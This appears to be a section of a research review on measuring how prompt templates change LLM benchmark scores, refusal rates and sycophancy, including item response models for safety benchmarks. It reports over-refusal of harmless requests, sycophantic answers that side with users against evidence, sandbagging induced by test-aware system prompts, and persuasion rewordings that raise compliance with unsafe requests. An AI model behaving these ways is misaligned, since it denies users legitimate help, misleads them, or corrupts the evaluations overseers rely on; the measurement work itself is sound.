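2 exp(−ε² / (2(v/(Kn²) + 2ε/(3K))))

Here v is an upper limit on the average variance of the scaled errors. It must be set in advance, but the evaluator normally doesn't know it. If the prediction errors have a standard deviation of at most 0.40, the formula gives about ± 3.7 points for 1,000 cells, compared with ± 2.5 from the bell curve. For a template with ten cells it gives ± 67 points, and even perfect predictions would only reduce this to ± 49.

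Tolochinsky and colleagues tested PULSE on public results that Wu and colleagues had collected. To find the best model 95% of the time, PULSE needed up to 46% fewer runs than plain UCB-E. They did not measure how often its intervals contained the true scores, and in the experiments the algorithm used UCB-E's standard bonus instead of the new interval.

They also tested a version that kept the real results and filled in the remaining cells with uncorrected predictions, which is how PromptEval computes its scores. This version did worst throughout, even worse than ignoring the predictions. Zhou and colleagues had more success with uncorrected predictions, partly because their algorithm chose the items whose predictions were most uncertain, whereas PULSE chooses items at random.

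### What changes when the rows are templates

Wu et al. and Tolochinsky et al. both used tables of models and questions. To estimate the mean of a template grid, an evaluator could give FAQ all 50,000 cells as one list of questions. FAQ's guarantee doesn't depend on the low-rank model, so PromptEval could make the predictions, as long as each prediction used only earlier results.

The four- to fivefold gain probably wouldn't carry over. FAQ had results from about 2,200 older models on the same questions, while few evaluators have even one earlier model's results for their whole pool of templates. Older results under a single standard template are easier to find and could still help estimate the mean, since they show which items are hard, and in our example items differ much more than templates do. An evaluator with no older results has only two cells per item, so the interval would probably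 be little narrower than the plain average's ± 2.9 points.

Even a large gain in efficiency isn't enough for single templates. If FAQ made ten cells as informative as 50, the standard error would still be about 6.5 points, more than twice the standard deviation of the true scores. The smallest budget in Wu and colleagues' tests was about 240 questions per model. Using that many for each of 100 templates would take 24,000 cells, almost half of our grid.

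PULSE could search for the best template with little change, although it too would need item patterns from older results. Like UCB-E, it would be less useful for estimating the 5% quantile, because it measures the worst templates least.

### This pool, or every template someone might write?

The intervals so far describe a fixed pool of templates, so they would shrink to zero if an evaluator ran every cell. But many evaluators want to know how the model would do under all wordings with the same meaning, and the 100 templates are only a sample of those wordings.

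The choice of templates adds little uncertainty to the mean of a large pool. If template scores have a standard deviation of 3 points, 100 randomly chosen templates add a standard error of 3/√100, or 0.3 points. The missing cells add 1.3 points, so the combined interval stays at about ±2.5 points. With only five templates, the choice of templates also adds 1.3 points, and running more items doesn't reduce that error.

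The choice of items raises the same problem. If the model's chance of success varies across items with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, treating 500 items as a sample of all possible questions adds another 1.3 points of standard error, which running more templates does not reduce.

Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025), in *ReliableEval*, address the uncertainty from the choice of templates. They treat each template as a random draw from all the variants that preserve the meaning, and ask how many are enough. Their standard is that the average score should be within 1 point of its true value at least 90% of the time. The procedure has four steps:

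1. Run a cheap reference model under 100 random templates.
2. For each smaller number n, draw many sets of n templates and record how far each set's average is from the average of all 100.
3. Find the smallest n for which 95% of the sets are within 1 point.
4. Run all the models under n randomly chosen templates, and report the distribution of scores.

They applied this to five models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on three benchmarks. The standard deviation of the template scores was about 3 points or less in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and benchmark, and between 5.6 and 7.1 points in the other three. Some of this variation has causes other than the templates. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, each template also used a new random sample of 1,000 questions.

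The procedure can underestimate how many templates are needed, because it compares each set with the same 100 templates the set came from. At n = 100 the difference is always zero. With a standard deviation of 3 points, the 95% cutoff in step 3 makes up for this, because it is stricter than the 90% standard. We would expect the procedure to give about 26 templates when about 25 are needed. But with a standard deviation of 7.1 points, we would expect it to give about 67 when about 137 are needed. Lior and colleagues also want the variance to be accurate to within 0.01, but the largest variance they found was 0.0051, so even an estimate of zero would pass.

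They found that Llama-3.1-8B gave a safe upper limit on the number of templates needed for the larger Llama-3.3-70B. Using a smaller model this way could make the first step take much less compute, but the finding comes from a single pair of related models. Other models needed different numbers of templates on the same benchmark, so a limit from one model may be too low for another.

Unlike PromptEval, ReliableEval runs every chosen template on all the selected items. On MMLU, this takes 100 × 5,700 = 570,000 runs for the reference model alone. No cells are missing, so the template scores have no error from that source, which allows a useful interval for a quantile. With 100 random templates, there is a 95% chance that the 5% quantile of scores across all possible templates lies between the second-lowest and eleventh-lowest observed scores. If the scores follow a bell curve centered on 70%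 with a standard deviation of 3 points, this interval is roughly 64% to 66%.

The wider claim is valid only if the templates are a random sample from the population the evaluator cares about. Such a sample is easy to get when a program can generate the population by combining listed separators, answer labels and instructions, but much harder when the population is everything users might type. A hundred paraphrases written by one language model are not a random sample of what users type, so a narrow interval around the average score on them doesn't show how the evaluated model would do with real users.

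## How do refusal and misbehavior rates change with the template?

Researchers developed and tested the methods described so far almost entirely on accuracy. An evaluator who wants to use them on refusals needs to know how much refusal rates vary between templates, and whether a template that raises refusals on one request also raises them on others. Published measurements of refusal rates are harder to interpret than those of accuracy, because many mix templates that reword a request with templates that tell the model to behave differently.

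### Rewordings and instructions

Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, measured how often 19 models refused questions about protein design. In a side experiment with 36 of the questions and five models, they varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. One version had no system prompt. Another gave the model the role of a researcher who uses judgment about risks, a third described the user as a credentialed scientist, and the last told the model to refuse when in doubt. Every model answered each question five times under each version, so each refusal rate comes from 180 runs:

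| Model | No system prompt | Researcher role | Credentialed user | Refuse when in doubt | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 94.4% | 97.2% | 100% | 100% | 5.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.6% | 83.3% | 87.2% | 80.6% | 6.7 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 35.6% | 35.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 15.0% | 7.8% | 4.4% | 31.1% | 26.7 |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 0% | 0% | 0% | 86.7% | 86.7 |

The range is at most 6.7 points for Anthropic's two Claude models and between 26.7 and 86.7 points for the others. But most of the variation in the last three rows comes from the instruction to refuse. Without that column, the range is zero for Mistral Large 3 and Nova Pro and 10.6 points for DeepSeek R1. Nova Pro's 86.7-point range is therefore evidence that it follows its system prompt, not that it is sensitive to wording.

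The Claude models' refusal rates could vary only on the harmless third of the questions, because both models refused every question in the two riskier thirds, whatever the system prompt. Anthropic's API marked most of these refusals as filtered content, and Weidener and colleagues infer that a filter in front of the model produced them. On the harmless third, Sonnet 4.6 refused 42% of the time with no system prompt and 62% when the system prompt described the user as a credentialed scientist. That difference is uncertain because it comes from only 12 questions. If it is real, a test set of only harmless questions would show a range of 20 points instead of 6.7.

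The scoring method changed which of two templates had the higher refusal rate. One of the three judge models labeled 58% of the responses "non-responsive", including long technical answers. When Weidener and colleagues counted that label as a refusal, DeepSeek R1 refused 93% of the time with no system prompt and 77% when told to refuse if in doubt. When they stopped counting it, the rates were 15% and 31%.

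An older and larger grid shows what a mixed pool does to the summaries. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *SORRY-Bench*, collected 440 potentially unsafe requests in 44 categories and made 20 altered versions of each, which gives 9,240 cells per model. They ran the full grid on eight models. For GPT-4o, the share of requests that the model carried out was:

| Versions | Number | Requests carried out |
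|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 1 | 30% |
| Changes of writing style | 6 | 32–49% |
| Translations | 5 | 26–32% |
| Encoded text | 4 | 0–46% |
| Added persuasion | 5 | 82–95% |

The mean over all 21 versions is 46%. If the benchmark had ten persuasion versions with similar results instead of five, the mean would be 54%, although the model would be the same. The upper quantiles depend almost entirely on the persuasion versions.

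Low compliance rates can also reflect a failure to understand the request. Xie and colleagues counted nonsensical replies as refusals, so a model that can't decode a request appears cautious. Some of the weaker models also carried out far fewer requests in less common languages, probably because they understood those languages poorly.

An evaluator can avoid much of this by sorting the templates before running them. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), a study of models that refuse harmless requests, generated rephrasings at three levels. A level 1 rephrasing keeps all the entities, events and actions of the original, a level 2 rephrasing may drop one of them, and a level 3 rephrasing may drop any number. Level 1 is a sensible standard for deciding which templates belong in a pool of rewordings. Templates that add an instruction, an argument or a claim about the user can go into separate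 pools and be summarized separately.

### How much do rewordings alone change refusals?

The best-controlled measurement comes from Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*. They tested five models on identical texts of 370 harmful requests, each written in five forms: the original, a paraphrase, a translation, a mixed-language version and an indirect phrasing. Refusal rates varied across the forms by 4 percentage points for GPT-4o and 13 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the other three models in between. No form increased harmful answers in all five models. Six of the 20 comparisons with the original wording were statistically significant, and most of those six showed fewer harmful answers. Most of the 20 comparisons had too little data to detect a modest effect.

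*How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan, 2025) introduces ParaGuard, a dataset with five paraphrases of each of 2,000 harmless requests that sound risky. Refusal rates ranged from 1.9% for Qwen 2.5 7B to 62.2% for Llama 2 13B. These rates show how models differ, but the dataset can't provide a refusal rate for each template because each request has its own paraphrases.

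Anonto and colleagues argue that models with similar overall refusal rates can differ in how consistently they refuse. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B both refused about 4.7% of the prompts, but 41% of Mistral's refusals exceeded their threshold for severe "confusion", compared with 0.4% of Qwen's. The confusion score compares a refused prompt with the five most similar prompts that the model accepted. It rises when the model processes the refused prompt differently from those neighbors, which need not be paraphrases of the same request. A model that accepts few prompts may score high simply because its nearest accepted prompts are far away. Counting the requests whose paraphrases received different decisions would be easier to interpret.

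Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, studied false refusals in three classification tasks, such as rating how offensive a text is. They tested 16 open models with 15 personas and nine prompts, which combined three phrasings with three answer formats. Running every combination on every text would have been too expensive, so they tested each text with ten randomly chosen combinations of persona and prompt, balanced over the whole sample. By their measure, the choice of model affected refusals most, followed by the task, the persona and the prompt.

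That ranking understates the effect of the answer format. When free to answer at length about offensiveness, Qwen1.5-32B refused 52% of the time and Gemma2-9B refused 40%. Across all three formats, their average refusal rates were 17% and 13%, almost exactly a third as high. Since the formats were about equally common, both models must have almost never refused when the prompt required only a label.

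Llama2-13B shows the opposite pattern. It refused 74% of the time in the open format but 87% overall, so it must have refused more often when the prompt demanded a label. Opposite effects partly cancel in an average over models, and the regression that Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues fitted had no interaction terms to separate them. Their scorer may also have contributed to the difference, because it counted any reply beginning with "No," as a refusal.

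The personas and formats change the task as well as the wording. With a persona, the model has to guess how someone else would rate the text, and when the prompt demands only a label, the model has less room to decline. Adding a persona raised refusals on the offensiveness task by 13 to 17 points for Llama3-8B, Qwen1.5-32B and Gemma2-9B.

In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 paraphrases of a prompt that offered a gamble, and a refusal meant declining the bet. When a wrong guess lost a point and a right one earned nothing, the models declined 93% to 99% of the time. With the same stakes attached to hard science questions, they declined only 6% to 42% of the time. Wu, Tam and colleagues pooled the paraphrases into one rate per model, so their results don't show how much the paraphrases differed. In our terms, their grid also has just one column, and it takes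 at least two columns to see an interaction.

### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to side with the user against the evidence. In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) measured it in 14 open models using about 42,000 factual questions. They added a right or wrong opinion to each question and presented the opinion in 21 ways.

When the prompt contained no opinion, average accuracy was 57%. A wrong opinion presented as shared by the user and the model lowered it to 28%. The next strongest version attributed the wrong answer to an expert and lowered accuracy by 16 points. Claims of expertise or authority by the user, and social pressure, made little difference, with accuracy varying by at most 2 points within each of these groups. Changing the stakes changed accuracy by at most 4 points.

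However, the strongest version also changes the question. It tells the model what "we" think the answer is and then asks what "we" think, whereas the other versions ask what "you" think. The literally correct reply is the opinion just given, even if that opinion is false. Part of the 29-point drop may therefore come from models answering the question as written.

Seo and colleagues also found that opinions had more influence on questions about people, the arts and sports. This suggests that a template's effect depends on the kind of item.

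*SyPS* (Huang, Fu and Ren, 2026) gave nine open models personal dilemmas and opinionated statements, each in eight versions. Versions that asked for reassurance or expressed distress often made the models more sycophantic. The paper's sensitivity score is the share of version pairs that received different labels, averaged over the items. If a model is sycophantic under seven of an item's eight versions, 7 of the 28 pairs differ and that item scores 0.25. The maximum is 16 of 28, or 0.57.

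One of the eight versions instructs the model to judge independently of the user. A model that always sides with the user except when told not to would score 0.25, the same as a model that changes its verdict because of one emotional remark. The score also can't distinguish a template that shifts every item the same way from one that shifts half of them up and half down.

None of these studies covers deception or sabotage, so an evaluator interested in those would have to measure the variation between templates from scratch.

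### When a template affects requests differently

A small example shows what such opposite shifts do to an estimate. Here are the chances that a model refuses two requests under two templates:

| Template | Request 1 | Request 2 | Template score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| B | 10% | 90% | 50% |

The templates have equal scores, and the language model refuses each request half the time on average across them, so an additive model such as the Rasch model predicts a 50% refusal rate in all four cells. These predictions give the correct score for both templates, but each cell is off by 40 percentage points. In log-odds, A is 4.4 above B on the first request and 4.4 below it on the second. The additive model uses the same difference between the templates for every request, and the best fit is zero.

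This can distort the template scores too. Suppose that half of a long list of requests behave like request 1 and half like request 2, and that we run each template on ten of them. If A and B each draw seven of the first kind, we should expect A to refuse 66% of its ten requests and B to refuse 34%. The two templates would then appear to differ by 32 points, even though their true scores are the same. The Rasch correction for difficulty doesn't help, because both kinds of request are equally difficult on average.

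As with the recall and calculation items earlier, giving every template the same number of requests of each kind reduces this error. PromptEval's balanced sampling doesn't control which kinds of request a template receives. Using five requests of each kind instead of ten random ones would cut the standard error of a plain average from 15.8 to 9.5 points. Random sampling would need about 28 requests per template to match that.

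Chance imbalances shrink as the evaluator runs more cells, but systematic ones don't. If template A runs only on the first kind of request, its estimate will approach 90% instead of 50%. An evaluator should therefore spread each template's cells across any categories that might matter, such as the request's topic or risk level.

The data of Zhou, Yao and colleagues show that real grids contain interactions. Imagine that their five wordings differed only in overall strictness, and that each pair of request and wording always gave the same result. The strictest wording would then refuse everything that any other wording refused. The share of requests with mixed decisions (refused under some wordings but not others) would equal the gap between the highest and lowest refusal rates. In fact it was at least 1.8 times as large for every model:

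| Model | Gap between refusal rates (points) | Requests with mixed decisions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.4 | 15–18% |
| GPT-4o | 4.0 | 15–18% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10.3 | 23.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.5 | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.0 | 38.6% |

Random variation between runs could also produce mixed decisions. To test for this, Zhou, Yao and colleagues ran the original wording of every request five times on GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, with both models set to choose the most likely words. The text of the answers often changed, but no request that got a safe answer in the first run got a harmful one in a later run. Chance therefore seems to explain little of the variation, at least for harmful answers and these two models.

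Harmful answers followed a similar pattern. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave them to at most 14.9% of the requests under any single wording, but to 27.8% under at least one of the five. The second figure would be 14.9% if the wordings differed only in how strict they made the model, and about 42% if results under different wordings were unrelated. It is about halfway between, so both the request itself and its pairing with a wording matter. For the other four models, the share of requests answered harmfully under at least one wording was closer to what a difference in strictness alone would produce.

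Some of the rewordings changed the request. The judge model rated the harmful intent as preserved in 92% to 94% of the paraphrased, translated and mixed-language versions, but in only 82% of the indirect ones. However, these changes explain little of the result, since the 27.8% figure fell only to 25.9% when Zhou, Yao and colleagues left out the versions that had lost the intent.

Models also refused some harmless requests only when they were reworded. Depending on the model, this happened with 6% to 18% of 250 safe prompts. As with accuracy, the average can stay stable while the results for individual requests change.

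### Testing for interactions in a small block

An evaluator can measure interactions before choosing a method, by running a small part of the grid in full:

1. Pick ten templates at random and 40 requests, with equal numbers from each category. Run all 400 pairs, twice each if the budget allows.
2. Hide a random fifth of the pairs, including both runs of each, and fit two models to the rest. The additive one is the Rasch model. The interactive one also gives each template its own effect on each category.
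3. Compare the predictions with the hidden results. A good measure is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened.
4. Repeat with each of the other fifths hidden, and average.

In the example with templates A and B, the additive model would have a log loss of ln 2, or 0.69, while an interactive model that had learned the true chances would have a log loss of 0.33. A difference that large would be obvious with 400 pairs. But if the chances were 60% and 40% instead of 90% and 10%, the interactive model could improve on the additive one by at most 0.02, and errors in estimating its extra parameters could cancel that gain. A tie between the two models therefore rules out large interactions between templates and categories, but not small ones.

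A tie can also occur when the interactions don't follow the categories, as when a wording happens to set off a refusal on one particular request. Repeated runs can reveal such interactions. In cells where the additive model predicts a 50% chance of refusal, two runs of the same cell should agree half the time if the prediction is right, but 82% of the time if the true chance is 90% in some cells and 10% in the others. Zhou, Yao and colleagues' repeated runs are an extreme case of such agreement.

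Interactions this specific are hard for any model to predict from a few cells. If the requests are a random sample, though, the interactions cause less error in the template scores than in the predictions for single requests.

The evaluator can also use the same block to test the scores directly, by keeping ten results per template, hiding the other 30, and comparing the estimated scores with the true ones from the full block. Repeating this with many random choices of ten shows how large the errors typically are, and whether spreading the cells over categories reduces them. A 400-cell block takes up 40% of a 1,000-cell budget, so the check makes most sense for someone who will use the same templates on several models. Zhou, Yao and colleagues have released 1,850 labeled responses for each of five models, so anyone can already try the comparison on a complete grid of five wordings.

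## Do item response models fit refusals and other tendencies?

Item response theory suits exams because a stronger student is more likely to get any given question right. Refusals may work the same way, with strictness in place of ability. Nobody appears to have tested PromptEval or matrix completion on refusals across many templates. The closest evidence comes from two 2026 studies that fitted item response models to safety benchmarks, but they compared different language models rather than different templates.

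### The two-parameter model and adaptive testing

Both studies use the two-parameter model (2PL), which adds a discrimination αⱼ for each item to the Rasch model:

P(Yᵢⱼ = 1) = σ(αⱼ(θᵢ − βⱼ))

If a 1 means a refusal, θᵢ is the strictness of row i, and βⱼ is the strictness at which a row has a 50% chance of refusing request j. The discrimination αⱼ sets how quickly the chance of refusal rises as strictness increases. The Rasch model gives every item the same discrimination.

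Some items are more useful than others for estimating θ. The usual measure is Fisher information, which for the 2PL is

Iⱼ(θ) = αⱼ² P(1 − P)

Here are three requests and a row with θ = 0:

| Request | α | β | Chance of refusal | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2% | 0.07 |

Requests 2 and 3 have the same discrimination, but the result on request 3 is almost certain in advance, so running it adds little information. Request 2 provides as much information as four requests like request 1.

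Adaptive testing uses this measure to choose each item in turn:

1. Start with an estimate of θ = 0.
2. Pick the unused item with the most information at the current estimate.
3. Run it and score the result.
4. Update the estimate. The usual method multiplies the likelihood of all results so far by a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and takes the peak.
5. Return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

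The bell curve keeps the estimate finite when all the results so far are the same. If the chosen items have a total information of I, the standard error of θ is about 1/√(1 + I). That is 0.30 after ten items like request 2 and 0.53 after ten like request 1.

The evaluator needs every item's difficulty and discrimination before running the first one, so these numbers have to come from other rows.

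### How much does adaptive choice save?

Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, tested adaptive choice on six safety benchmarks. They coded each result as safe or unsafe, set ten models aside, and fitted the 2PL to the rest. They then ranked the ten test models by estimated θ and compared this ranking with the one from full-benchmark scores. The table shows how many items the adaptive method needed for an average rank correlation of 0.90, and how well the same number of random items did:

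| Benchmark | Models | Items | Adaptive items for 0.90 | Correlation with as many random items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 82 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 77 | 1,000 | 51 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | 77 | 400 | 17 | 0.92 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 77 | 100 | 20 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 29 | 1,273 | 78 | 0.86 |
| SafetyBench | 29 | 11,435 | not reached with 3,000 | 0.97 |

Wherever adaptive item choice reached a correlation of 0.90, it cut the number of runs by at least 80%, and by 99.9% on AIR-Bench. But choosing items at random achieves much of the same reduction. On AIR-Bench, 38 random items gave a correlation of 0.93 and cut runs by 99.3%. On HarmBench, random choice was as good as adaptive choice.

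On SafetyBench, choosing items adaptively gave a correlation of only 0.82 after 3,000 items, while choosing them randomly reached 0.90 with about 556. Estimates of θ from 3,000 random items gave 0.97, so the estimation of θ was not the problem. One possible cause is that only 19 models were left to estimate the parameters of more than 11,000 items. With so few models, some items look highly discriminating by chance, and adaptive testing favors those items.

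SafetyBench and WMDP are also multiple-choice tests, so they provide less evidence about tendencies than the other four. WMDP tests knowledge of biology that could help someone make a weapon, and a wrong answer counts as safe.

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) ran a larger study in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, with eight benchmarks, 5,255 items and 192 models. They collected one response from each model to each item at temperature zero, where a model chooses its most likely words. They fitted the 2PL to three quarters of the models and tested it on the rest, repeating this over 20 random splits. They mainly measured the error in the estimated benchmark score, which is closer to what an evaluator of templates needs than a ranking is.

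On HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, ten adaptively chosen items gave errors 18% to 34% lower than ten random ones, and required only 1% to 3% as much evaluation as the full benchmark. With 25 items, the errors were 4% to 21% lower. With 50, random choice matched or beat adaptive choice on five of the eight benchmarks. But on an average of all eight, it took about 55 random items to match 25 adaptive ones.

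Random choice may catch up for at least two reasons. A benchmark may have only a few very informative items, and Spagliardi and colleagues point out that a larger random sample will include some of them anyway. Adding items also reduces random error but doesn't remove the bias from a wrong item response model, which Maia Polo and colleagues warned about.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also built three fixed tests of 25 items each, which any evaluator can reuse without an adaptive procedure. The tests' typical errors were between 4 and 7 points, slightly smaller than those of random tests of the same length. The tests are accurate enough to tell a strict model from a lenient one, but they would not detect many of the differences between templates, because a model's refusal rate varied across wordings by only 4 to 13 points in Zhou, Yao and colleagues' data.

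### Do safety items measure one thing?

A model with one θ per row assumes that a single quantity drives all the results. To test this, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated a separate θ on each benchmark for 134 models and ran a factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying quantities that explain the correlations between the estimates. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%. They interpret the three as follows:

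- **Refusal strictness.** HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both contain harmful requests, had a correlation of 0.89. OR-Bench-Hard contains harmless requests that look harmful and rewards answering them. Its correlations with the other two were between −0.67 and −0.77, so models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones.
- **Truthfulness.** This factor covers TruthfulQA and, less obviously, Do-Not-Answer, a set of requests that a model should decline. It was almost unrelated to refusal strictness.
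- **Contextual harm.** This factor covers AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, and Health-ORSC, a set of health questions. Its correlation with refusal strictness was 0.65.

Some of their statistical criteria favored two factors instead of three, and they treat "at least two" as the safer conclusion. An evaluator should therefore fit refusals and truthfulness separately. The correlations within refusals are strong, so a single level of strictness is a reasonable starting point there.

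The same study tested the Rasch model's assumption that every item has the same discrimination. It used a likelihood-ratio test, which checks whether extra parameters improve the fit by more than chance would. The test rejected equal discriminations on all eight benchmarks, and the fitted discriminations varied by about a factor of ten within each benchmark.

Even so, the 2PL may not always give better estimates. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalizes each parameter, was better with equal discriminations on seven of the eight benchmarks. The discriminations probably do differ, but they are hard to estimate even with about 170 models. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted the 2PL separately to two halves of the models, the 25 HarmBench items that discriminated most in one half kept only 38% of their discrimination in the other. Adding a penalty for extreme values raised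 this to 76%.

### Would this work for templates?

Both studies support using item response theory on safety items, but neither tests estimation across templates within one model.

Discriminations are even harder to estimate from a sparse grid of templates. With 100 templates and 500 items, the 2PL has 1,098 free parameters, which is more than the number of results if the evaluator runs only 1,000 cells. The evaluator could use discriminations estimated from other models, but the requests that separate models may not separate templates. Leaving out discriminations harms template scores less than it harms adaptive testing, because a template's fitted level still roughly reflects its average effect when the items are a random sample.

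The information formula is still useful for choosing requests. At equal discrimination, a request the model refuses half the time provides about 13 times as much information as one it refuses 98% of the time. If most requests in a test set are ones the model almost always refuses or almost always answers, the borderline requests provide most of the evidence about how templates differ. An evaluator who knew which requests were borderline could run every template on them.

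That approach has two problems. First, the refusal rate on borderline requests isn't the refusal rate on the whole set, so the evaluator has to rely on the fitted model for all the other requests. Second, without the bell curve, ten borderline requests with a discrimination of 1 still leave a standard error of about 0.63 in a template's level, or about 16 percentage points near a refusal rate of 50%.

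The study by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also includes an experiment closer to the case of prompt templates. They wanted to detect sandbagging, which means behaving differently during a test to distort its result. They used system prompts that told a model it was being tested and should be as cautious as possible. Some prompts applied to every request, and others only to the category of harm where the model was weakest or to requests with a trigger phrase. Each run used 196 HarmBench requests.

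For each run, they estimated θ and computed a person-fit statistic, which compares the likelihood of the observed results with what the 2PL would predict at that θ. A run has a poor fit if the model refuses requests that only strict models refuse and answers ones that nearly all models refuse. They set the threshold so that it flagged 10% of ordinary models:

| Where the caution applied | Change in θ | Runs with a poor fit |
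|---|---|---|
| Every request | +1.69 (median) | 35% |
| The model's weakest category | +0.24 to +0.35 | 90% |
| Requests with a trigger phrase | +0.24 to +0.35 | 97% |

General caution mostly acted as the 2PL assumes, by raising the model's strictness (θ). For a request with a discrimination of 1, raising θ by 1.69 would increase the chance of refusal from 50% to 84%. Selective caution barely changed θ but created what we call interactions, producing results that are very unlikely under the 2PL.

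This is only indirect evidence about rewordings, since the prompts told the models how to behave and there were only about 30 runs of each kind. Wording also affected the fit, as 70% of the runs fit poorly when the prompt for general caution offered an incentive, compared with about 20% for the other two versions.

Still, the same check could help with templates. If a template fits poorly, its effect probably differs between requests, so its estimated score is less reliable. In a partial repeat, the check worked about as well with 100 requests, but ten cells per template would be far too few.

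### When too much is as bad as too little

In the 2PL, a higher θ always makes a response of 1 more likely. That is reasonable for ability, but many tendencies are harmful at either extreme. For example, models that avoid all risk and models that are reckless both make bad decisions.

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, handle this by multiplying two logistic curves. Each item has a lower limit l and an upper limit u, and the chance of success is high when θ lies between them:

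P(success) = A × σ(a′(θ − l)) × σ(a′(u − θ))

The first curve is low when the model has too little of the tendency, and the second is low when it has too much. The other two quantities depend on r, half the width of the interval, and on a basic slope a:

- a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1 makes the curves steeper when the interval is narrow, which keeps the chance of success near 50% at each limit.
- A = 1/σ(a′r)² makes the chance of success exactly 1 in the middle of the interval.

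In one of their examples, a model chooses between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. The second option is correct because it has the highest expected value, $15. Positive values of θ mean risk aversion, and the item's limits are −3 and 1. With a = 1, the formula gives:

| Risk aversion θ | −4 | −3 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of choosing correctly | 17% | 54% | 100% | 90% | 54% | 17% |

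The full formula, called 2x2PL, reduces to the ordinary 2PL as the upper limit goes to infinity, because the second curve approaches 1.

GPT-4.1 reads each item and assigns its limits using a written rubric, so the limits don't have to be fitted to the results of many models. This could help a lot with a sparse grid, where the evaluator would otherwise have to estimate hundreds of item difficulties from two cells each. Once the limits and the slope are known, only θ is left to estimate, and maximum likelihood can do that from a single row.

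Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested this on 12 models and four tendencies: a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, extraversion, and a habit of answering questions beyond one's knowledge. Each tendency had about 250 easy multiple-choice questions. They ran every model without a system prompt and with each of seven system prompts, which asked for levels of the tendency from −3 to +3. The results for each model form a small, complete grid with system prompts as rows.

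The estimated θ usually followed the requested level. The correlation between the two was at least 0.90 in 37 of the 48 combinations of model and tendency. Extraversion was the main exception, with only four of the 12 models reaching 0.90 and one as low as 0.12. For o1 at the lowest requested level of overconfident answering, the estimate was −13.7 with an uncertainty of ±393. This is a known problem with maximum likelihood, which doesn't give a finite estimate for some patterns of results.

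So the two-sided model can place different prompts for one language model on a common scale. But these prompts called for large changes in behavior, and each estimate used every question, so the experiment doesn't show whether ten results per prompt would be enough to detect the effect of rewording a prompt.

They also tested whether tendencies help to predict which questions a model gets right. One classifier used ratings of the 18 abilities that each question requires, and another also used the ratings for tendencies. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the chance that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is guesswork. On a set of questions where half had no answer in the given text, adding the tendencies raised the average AUROC by about 0.02. On six ordinary benchmarks, adding them raised it by 0.019 when the classifier had not trained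 on the benchmark. When it had trained on other questions from the same benchmarks, the gain was only 0.0015, too small to distinguish from chance.

### Did the model refuse, and should it have?

An evaluator rarely needs the two-sided formula to estimate a refusal rate. Whether a model refuses can depend on strictness in one direction only, while whether it was right to refuse depends on the request. Suppose half of the requests are harmful and half are harmless, and three templates differ by 1 in log-odds:

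| Template | Refuses harmful requests | Refuses harmless requests | Refusal rate | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 77% | 4% | 40% | 86% |
| Medium | 90% | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| Strict | 96% | 23% | 60% | 86% |

The Rasch model fits the refusals in this example exactly, because each template shifts the log-odds of refusal by the same amount on every request. If we score correct decisions instead, the strict template does better than the lenient one on harmful requests and worse on harmless ones. The change in scoring has created an interaction between template and request, which the Rasch model can't represent.

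The remedy is to fit the model to refusals and then convert each prediction into the chance of a correct decision. For a harmless request with a 23% predicted chance of refusal, that chance is 77%. The evaluator can then average these chances for each template.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues show how much the direction of scoring affects estimates of model rankings. They averaged the scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard and estimated the resulting ranking of models from 25 adaptively chosen items. When each benchmark rewarded what its designers considered correct, the rank correlation was 0.79. When they reversed the scoring of OR-Bench-Hard, so that all three benchmarks measured strictness, the correlation rose to 0.96. Strictness is easier to estimate, though an evaluator may care more about correct decisions.

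The two-sided formula is needed when a model can fail the same item by being too strict or too lenient. For example, the best answer to an ambiguous medical question might give general information and advise seeing a doctor. An overly strict model refuses, and an overly lenient one recommends a dose. A scorer that records only whether the answer was good gives both failures a 0. If the scorer also recorded which failure occurred, the evaluator could instead use an ordered model, such as the graded response model for judges.

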